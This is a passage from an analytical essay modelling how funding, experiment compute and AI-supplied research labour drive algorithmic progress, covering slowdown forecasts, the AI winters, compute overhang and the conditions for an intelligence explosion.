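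Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of progress, which is δ · L^λ / A^β. If β is above 0, every improvement in A lowers this rate unless L rises to compensate. To hold the rate steady while A doubles, L has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The ratio λ/β, usually called the returns to research, therefore determines how fast a research budget must grow:

| Returns to research (λ/β) | Growth in labour needed each time A doubles |
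|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times |

On this model, a constant budget buys slowing progress for as long as people do the research, and steady progress requires funders who pay more every year. It is consistent with the record so far, in which spending has multiplied while efficiency has risen at a roughly steady rate. (If AI systems supply the labour, L itself rises with A, and the budget may no longer have to.)

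The basic equation leaves out experiment compute. The economist Karthik Tadepalli explains why this matters in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026): researchers without compute cannot find out which ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

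L^0.55 · E^0.45

where E is research compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling only one of them achieves less.

The formula assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If the inputs are poorer substitutes, an alternative is a weighted harmonic mean, 1 ÷ (0.55/L + 0.45/E), which gives the scarcer input more influence. The table below shows how several changes immediately affect the speed of progress, starting from L = E = 1 and ignoring that ideas get harder to find.

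| Change in inputs | Greenblatt's formula | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| Twice the compute | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| Twice both | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 times the labour | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Half the compute | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| A tenth of the compute | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The two formulas give nearly the same results for small changes, so it would be hard to distinguish them using data from ordinary years. Their results differ greatly when the changes are large. With a hundred times the labour and no additional chips, progress is 12.6 times as fast under one formula and barely twice as fast under the other. Under both, a developer that loses half its compute keeps roughly 70% of its speed, and one that loses all its compute makes no progress.

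Tadepalli applies the first formula to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Suppose that AI tools double the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers. Progress rises by 46%, and additional compute becomes more valuable because the company has more ideas to test. If it also doubles its compute, progress doubles. Crediting AI with the whole doubling would ignore the contribution of the compute Anthropic bought. After accounting for such purchases, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

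Anthropic could raise its compute spending from $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter only because customers and investors had supplied the money. METR could reply that AI caused the chip purchases by making them worthwhile. That is a fair account of why Anthropic wanted the chips, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic could afford them.

### Larger budgets and better methods

A larger budget can improve a model directly, by paying for a bigger training run, or indirectly, by paying for research into better methods. To separate these two effects, researchers need a measure of capability that works across many years. No single test does this, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one.

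Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by combining many tests. They give each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D, on the same scale, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α is a number for each test that governs how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The principle resembles chess ratings, which can compare two players who have never met if they have faced some of the same opponents. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

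They found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The capability scores also correlate with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An improvement of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon more than seven times as long.

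Ho and colleagues then compared the capability scores with data on training compute. Some of the improvement would have come from additional compute even with unchanged methods, and they attribute the rest to better software. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a model needed 10^25 operations one year, an equally capable model would need about 1.7 × 10^24 the next.

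The estimate has the same weaknesses as the tests it relies on. Developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and few tests capture the complications of real work. The estimate also treats capability as a single number, although models differ in what they are good at. For instance, Anthropic's models did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that involved images. "Software" in this estimate includes the data that developers pay for, so they bought some of the sixfold gain fairly directly.

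Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. That estimate is based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, including levels that better models had already passed, and it counts training after pretraining. At the low end, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 1.3 times a year.

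The table shows what each estimate would imply if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the long-run rate MacAskill and Moorhouse give. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so the shares are based on the logarithms of those gains.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth in effective compute due to better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 1.3 | 15% |
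| Earlier study, pretraining only | 3 | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 54% |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 65% |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 73% |

The same estimates imply different returns to research. When A and the research input both grow steadily, λ/β is the ratio of their growth rates, again in logarithms. If the input has grown fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, a threefold annual gain in efficiency implies returns of about 0.8, and a sixfold gain implies about 1.3. The threshold is 1, above which AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips would keep speeding up, at least in the version of the equation without experiment compute. The calculation is crude because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving customers and the number of researchers has presumably grown more slowly. But it shows that doubling the efficiency estimate can change whether the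 model predicts an explosion.

Kaplan's account from inside Anthropic supports the higher estimates. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly guesses that it accounts for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute. If outsiders also overestimated the compute used for earlier models, and by a larger margin each year, then studies like that of Ho and colleagues have attributed to compute gains that came from better methods.

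A run of 10^26 operations costs little compared with these budgets. An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as its unit, can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100. If the chips average 40% of their rated speed, the run takes 35 million chip-hours and costs about $70 million, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be less than 4% of that bill.

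So Anthropic's spending has not produced progress mainly by making the final training run bigger, yet Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if Anthropic, like the companies that Denain and Wu studied, uses most of its research compute to find out what works. In that case, the share of progress that statisticians attribute to algorithms also depends on funding, which pays for experiments, data and salaries.

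*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also supports this view. Byrnes draws on it to argue that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Five smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined together raised efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

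Byrnes gives an example of how this misleads. In it, the transformer is N times as efficient as the older design in a run of the size common in 2018, and 10N times as efficient in a run of the size common in 2025. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then done nothing but pay for larger runs, the usual method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though nobody had invented anything in the meantime.

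The Chinchilla correction shows that making a discovery can also require large training runs. Byrnes suggests that researchers took years to find the mistake partly because it made little difference until runs became huge, and partly because finding it required a series of massive runs. A laboratory limited to small experiments might never have noticed it.

He suspects that developers also count some of the same gains twice. In 2025 Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of 4 a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips. Connecting them is difficult, so the figure falls to 40% until its engineers find a way to restore it to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, while an outsider sees only that it has more chips and uses them as well as before.

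Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and Gundlach and colleagues' data end in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Kaplan knows much more about what Anthropic has done, but he works for a company that sells the results and publishes few of the details. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Byrnes's low figure leaves out better data, which he thinks has mattered a great deal, while Kaplan is describing the improvement as a whole.

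OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the language model GPT-2 in 2019. A small project called nanochat matches it for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering tailored to the chips, and 8 from better data. Almost anyone can afford $73, but that figure excludes what other people had already paid to produce the carefully filtered educational text, specialized chips and seven years of published research that the project started from.

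Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, present a formal model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits their model but would also fit one in which methods improve independently of that investment. When two quantities grow steadily together, it is hard to tell whether one causes the other. To distinguish the two models, researchers would need a period in which spending growth changed sharply and developers reported what happened to their methods.

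Byrnes himself expects this dependence on large budgets to end. He thinks a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models and will need neither large amounts of training data nor much compute, so a small group could test ideas quickly and cheaply. If he is right, the current link between budgets and progress is specific to language models, and large funders will matter much less once somebody finds the alternative. But he offers no working example of such a system, and developers are planning their spending on the assumption that the need for compute will keep growing.

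## What happens to progress when spending slows or stops

Spending on frontier AI has grown so steadily that nobody has yet seen a modern developer do research on a flat or falling budget. Estimates of how that would affect progress come from economic models based on the years of growth, and from the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funders withdrew from a much smaller field.

### Growing, flat and zero compute

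The research production function can be rewritten so that the scarce input is experiment compute, E, instead of researchers:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then δ · E^λ / A^β.

If E grows exponentially, A eventually does too, with log A growing λ/β times as fast as log E. If A grows faster than this, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down; if A grows more slowly, progress speeds up. With compute growing fourfold a year and λ/β at 0.9, efficiency eventually grows by a factor of 4^0.9, or about 3.5, each year.

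**If E is flat**, δ · E^λ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k · A^(1−β). Collecting the A terms on one side gives A^(β−1) dA = k dt. Integrating from A = 1 at time zero then gives

A = (1 + βkt)^(1/β)

Efficiency keeps rising indefinitely, but only as a power of time. The table's figures are based on the assumption that efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year when compute stopped growing.

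| Years after the freeze | If compute had kept growing | Flat compute, β = 0.5 | Flat compute, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 525 | 17 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 276,000 | 53 | 14 |

Freezing compute has little effect on progress at first. Efficiency is still improving at the old rate when compute stops growing, and with β = 1 that rate takes about ten months to halve. Someone who measured progress three months after a freeze could easily conclude that money hardly mattered. A decline in compute slows progress more. If experiment compute halves every year, with β = 1 and λ = 0.9, efficiency never exceeds about three times its starting level.

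If compute (E) is zero, dA/dt is zero and efficiency does not change. This follows from the equation, where compute multiplies everything else, but nobody has confirmed it by observation.

Compute can keep growing when spending is flat, because chips get cheaper. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the yearly improvement in performance per dollar at about 1.3 times. If a developer spent the same amount on renting chips every year, its compute would therefore still grow exponentially, but much more slowly. With λ/β at 0.9, its efficiency would grow about 1.27 times a year and its effective compute about 1.65 times. It would need more than five years to match the gain from one year of fourfold growth in compute.

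### A forecast for slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues use this equation to estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that experiment compute is the only input to research on algorithms. They also assume that developers divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

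γ · (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

where γ expresses how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant as well. If it stays constant, the two growth rates are proportional, and halving one halves the other.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from other tests and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope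 explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained small and large versions of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the flattening might be real. The test also compares large and small models built with the same methods, so it can show what extra training compute does but not whether growth in experiment compute caused the methods to improve. That causal link is the part of the model that matters most for funding.

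To illustrate proportional growth, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold. The efficiency figure is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. At these rates, effective compute grows 4 × 3.5 = 14-fold a year. If both growth rates halve in logarithmic terms, each annual multiple falls to its square root, and effective compute grows 2 × 1.87, or about 3.7-fold, a year.

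| | Present growth | Half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, per year | 4 times | 2 times |
| Efficiency, per year | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Effective compute, per year | 14 times | 3.7 times |
| Effective compute, after two years | 196 times | 14 times |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 7 months | 14 months |

The last row uses their estimate of γ, about 0.45. Everything takes twice as long in the slower case. Even at that pace, if compute per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, the developer has to raise its spending by about half every year.

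Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Compute is projected to keep growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers would pass the easier ones before the slowdown began.

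Leaving out human researchers makes only a modest difference to the forecast. When they are added as a second input, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Holding γ constant makes the forecast too optimistic. If γ falls as models get larger, one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

The assumption that experiment compute is the only research input matters far more, because it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In this model, a more capable AI contributes nothing to research because it does not add to experiment compute. If compute stays flat, progress has to follow the slowing curve in the first table. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model applies only while compute is the bottleneck. Their estimates of how much a slowdown would delay progress therefore assume that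 AI cannot replace compute, and are not evidence for that assumption.

### The forecast beside newer measurements

The trend behind the forecast has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated recent models' time horizons using more tasks, including twice as many that take a person at least eight hours.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
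| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If growth in the time horizon is always proportional to growth in compute, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 21-fold a year to explain the faster trend since 2024. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown three- or fourfold a year, so most of the speed-up must have come from something else.

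A new kind of training is the most likely cause of the acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

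This could be consistent with a modified version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which a change of method sped up progress but slower spending would still slow it. Part of the speedup may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. They cannot sustain that once it takes up a large share.

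The recent doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI, bears more directly on whether compute is the only input that matters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute already holds research back severely, though it might do so later. That seems right, but Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, and nobody has yet observed AI labour speeding up research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

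All these rates depend on how people measure capability, and measuring it is getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But the doubling times look fairly robust to errors in the human task times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

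A bigger problem is that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at an hour, which probably exaggerates the speed-up since 2023. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best time horizon then rose from about 60 minutes to 320 between February and November 2025, doubling about every four months, and all of that growth was above the easier range.

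AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on tasks inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes and 41 times as long as those Google observes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the older, slower trend may be a better guide to useful research work, even though it no longer fits the test results.

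### How much compute new ideas need

In the production function, compute is a single quantity that speeds up all research equally. With λ at 0.9, cutting experiment compute a thousandfold would slow progress about 500-fold. The history of individual discoveries suggests a much smaller effect.

Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips, fewer than a university department might own. A quarter took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. At the chip speed and price used earlier for a frontier training run, that is 14 chip-hours, or less than $30.

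These figures cover only published experiments, and most of a laboratory's compute may go to ideas that fail. Barnett also left out later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, and he had no data on the secret methods of closed developers. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about a thousand H100s. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would presumably use them more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

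Discovering a method also costs less than getting its full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to individual innovations, but could account for less than a hundredfold in small training runs. They extrapolated that, at the scale of 2023, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction contributed 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

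Their experiments used very small models, so this is a long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, the transformer cost less than $30 of computing to test, but its value became clear only after years of rising budgets. Many researchers could still invent things during a spending freeze. The freeze would do more harm to the growth in training runs that has made some inventions so valuable, so the flat-compute curves in the first table may be too optimistic.

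### The AI winters

Funders have abandoned AI before. In 1966 a committee advising the American government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the National Research Council ended its support after spending about $20 million. A 1969 law required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work with a definite military purpose instead of open-ended research. By 1974, money for AI projects was hard to find. DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech recognition contract with Carnegie Mellon University because the system understood spoken English only if the words came in a particular order.

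In the early 1970s, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had not delivered what researchers had promised. The government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Work continued at a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, but large-scale funding did not return until 1983, when Britain responded to a Japanese programme.

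The cuts hit big projects hardest, but the field kept growing. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, and he argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. Membership is a poor measure of discoveries, but this growth makes it unlikely that research stopped. Neural networks, on which today's models are based, had particular trouble attracting money after an influential critique in 1969, but a few people kept working on the theory. By the mid-1980s they had a practical way to train networks with several layers, called backpropagation, and interest revived.

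In the second collapse, AI lost both commercial and government money. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion on AI, mostly on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers built for AI programming. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines, and a half-billion-dollar industry disappeared within a year. At about the same time, DARPA's new head of computing cut AI funding severely. Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its goals, and companies gave up many of their expert systems because they were costly to maintain and made absurd mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

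Again, some of the work survived. A military planning program from the DARPA years saved billions of dollars in the first Gulf War. Many researchers called their field "machine learning" or "informatics", partly because "artificial intelligence" put funders off. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest with half as many errors as the runner-up. Its creators trained it with backpropagation, by then more than 25 years old, on two graphics cards developed with money from people who wanted better computer games.

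The AI winters are a poor guide to the size of a future slowdown. Funders withdrew because results had disappointed them, so slow progress was at least as much a cause of the cuts as a result of them. Research was also much cheaper. Someone who lost a grant in 1975 could keep working on a university computer, but nobody can train a frontier model that way. The winters do show that a field can keep its people and ideas through a long shortage of money. They also show that recovery can take decades, since the revival needed chips that were still decades away in the 1970s and whose development AI researchers did not pay for.

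### Compute overhang

If chips keep improving while AI research is stopped, progress may jump when the research resumes. The chips that become available or cheaper in the meantime are known as a compute overhang. Suppose every developer stops training frontier models for three years, and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. When training resumes, the same budget buys about 2.7 times as much compute (1.4³). At Barnett's rate of 1.3, it buys about 2.2 times as much.

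At fourfold annual growth, compute takes about nine months to increase 2.7-fold. Developers would therefore get about nine months' growth all at once, which could be dangerous if they had no time to test the resulting models. But they would still be more than two years behind where they would have been without the halt, since three years of growth at that rate would have multiplied their compute by 64.

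The overhang is far larger if companies keep buying chips during the halt. They might do this under a ban on large training runs, because they would still need chips to serve customers. The full 64-fold increase in compute could then be available on the day the ban ended, along with any better methods researchers had found in small experiments. A collapse in funding would not have this effect, because companies would stop buying chips.

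One objection to the smaller estimate is that chips improve because somebody pays for new designs and factories. If demand fell and the yearly improvement dropped from 1.4 times to 1.15, the gain over three years would be only 1.5 times. This objection would have been weak in the 1970s, when AI researchers bought too few computers to affect the industry, but it is much stronger now that a handful of companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Makers of phones and games consoles would still pay for better general chips, but nobody else has much reason to pay for chips designed to train very large models.

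In the short run, a crash might make compute cheaper. The data centres would still exist, and owners or creditors who had lost their best customers would rent them out at whatever price they could get. The compute available for experiments could stay level for several years after spending on new chips stopped, if somebody paid for electricity and salaries. Until the chips wore out, a fairly small funder could afford experiments that only the largest developers can run today.

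## Whether AI that does the research still needs funders

A small funder who rented idle data centres after a crash would still have to pay researchers. If AI systems could do all the researchers' work, the funder would have no salaries to pay, and each improvement in efficiency would let the same chips do more research. This feedback is the strongest reason to think funding will eventually stop mattering.

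### Adding AI labour to the equation

While people do the research, the labour term L in the research production function grows only if somebody hires more of them. Once AI systems do it, L is C × A, compute times efficiency. Ord puts this into the equation, which becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With human researchers, the exponent on A was 1 − β. When AI does the research, the exponent rises to 1 − β + λ, because better algorithms enlarge the workforce. If λ is greater than β, the exponent exceeds 1 and progress accelerates without any new chips.

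Different writers on this subject often use r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the returns to research, λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but an r of 1.4 in one paper may be an r of 2 in another.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−1.4), or about 0.76, times as long as the one before. If the owner of the chips takes half of them away, C^λ falls to 0.5^0.8 of its former value, so progress runs at about 57% of its former speed. The table shows how many months it takes to reach each level of efficiency if the first doubling takes a year with all the chips.

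| Gain in efficiency | All the chips | Half the chips | A tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 21 | 76 |
| 4 times | 21 | 37 | 133 |
| 8 times | 28 | 49 | 177 |
| 16 times | 33 | 58 | 210 |
| 32 times | 37 | 65 | 235 |

Progress accelerates in all three columns, so in this model a partial cut delays an explosion but does not prevent it. With a tenth of the chips, a 32-fold gain takes nearly twenty years instead of three.

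Whether funders keep this much influence depends on the returns to research. Efficiency grows at a percentage rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β), so if λ is greater than β, rising efficiency can gradually make up for missing chips.

| Returns to research (λ/β) | Chips needed to keep the same growth rate after a 16-fold gain in efficiency | Doublings of efficiency that make up for losing half the chips |
|---|---|---|
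| 0.8 | twice as many | no number is enough |
| 1 | the same number | no number is enough |
| 1.07 | 17% fewer | 15 |
| 2 | 75% fewer | 2 |

If returns are 2, research soon becomes so cheap that a much smaller funder could sustain it. If returns are only slightly above 1, there may still be an explosion, but it will depend on its funders for almost its whole duration. The usual question of whether returns exceed 1 is therefore not enough to judge how much funding matters.

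Ord points out that this equation describes an efficiency explosion, in which the same chips run more and more researchers, rather than strictly an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the equation has no term for experiments, so it is too optimistic if the extra researchers have nothing to test their ideas on.

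### Whether labour can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, address this with the elasticity of substitution, an economist's measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce experiment compute without limit. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the total. Greenblatt's formula, L^0.55 · E^0.45, is the borderline case of exactly 1. For a fixed stock of chips, they derive a different condition for an explosion in each case:

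| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's exponent is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. The middle condition is much stricter than it looks. With λ at 0.8, β at 0.4 and labour's exponent at 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.44, just enough to meet the condition. Each doubling then takes only about 3% less time than the last, instead of 24%. If labour's exponent were 0.5, there would be no acceleration.

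The elasticity estimate uses data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If developers responded by buying far more compute for each employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The data fit this pattern, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

But the models also grew. An experiment that reveals something useful about a very large model may itself have to be large, so the same number of operations may allow fewer useful experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with compute measured in frontier-sized experiments, meaning research compute divided by training compute. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet developers devoted a growing share of their spending to them, which suggests that developers could not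 do without experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

These two results imply opposite answers about funding. If the first is right, a fixed stock of chips could support an intelligence explosion. If the second is right, the AIs doing the research would soon need more chips, and progress would again depend on someone buying them.

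The data are too weak to settle the matter. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate could be badly wrong if that fraction changed over the decade, though its exact value matters little if it stayed constant. There is also some evidence against the first estimate. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the result completely, which should not have happened if operations were the right measure.

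The need for funders depends heavily on how well AI systems that do research can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability stays constant, as it would if AI systems were no better at it than people. If it improves as the systems do, the shortage of experiments eases without anyone buying more chips.

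### Efficiency and capability

The equation L = C × A also treats all research labour as interchangeable. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this example to argue for a different model, in which AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can improve in capability, the share of those tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

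Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone. If AI can do half the tasks and becomes so efficient that its labour costs almost nothing, people still have to do the other half. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another, research capacity can then reach only about 6 times what those people would achieve without AI, or about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks. If capability rises while efficiency stays the same, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed amount of compute is spread across all of them, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

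Improvements in capability and in efficiency each have their own returns to research, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability from METR's time horizons and the returns for efficiency from published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

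He then ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress made the most difference. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate precisely would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other quantities would remove only 24%.

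The simulations behind the 49% figure hold the stock of chips and the number of human researchers constant, so the figure already depends on someone continuing to power the chips and pay the staff. The simulations also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

That omission matters because the efficiency estimate is close to the threshold. If experiment compute were fixed and had the weight that Greenblatt gives it, only 55% of the returns would feed back into research. The central estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.59, and efficiency returns would have to exceed 1.8 for an explosion. This is a rough combination of two separate models, but it suggests that the chance of an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is considerably under 50%. Tadepalli's interval still includes 1.8, so an explosion isn't ruled out.

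Tadepalli's model also always requires human researchers. The share of tasks that only they can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and because every task is necessary, research would stop if they all left. This follows from the formula he chose for capability rather than from the data, and AI systems might one day be able to do every task.

### The length of each round

In all these models, each small gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a better AI model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines how explosive the process can be.

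He proves that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also get shorter, but their total grows without limit. The size of each round's gain hardly matters. If no round can be shorter than, say, a week, growth never reaches infinity, however much each round achieves.

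An explosion doesn't need infinite growth, but if each round multiplied efficiency by the same factor, a minimum time per round would also end the acceleration. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start as a steady exponential at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as AI takes over and the rounds shorten, settle into a much faster steady exponential, and eventually plateau.

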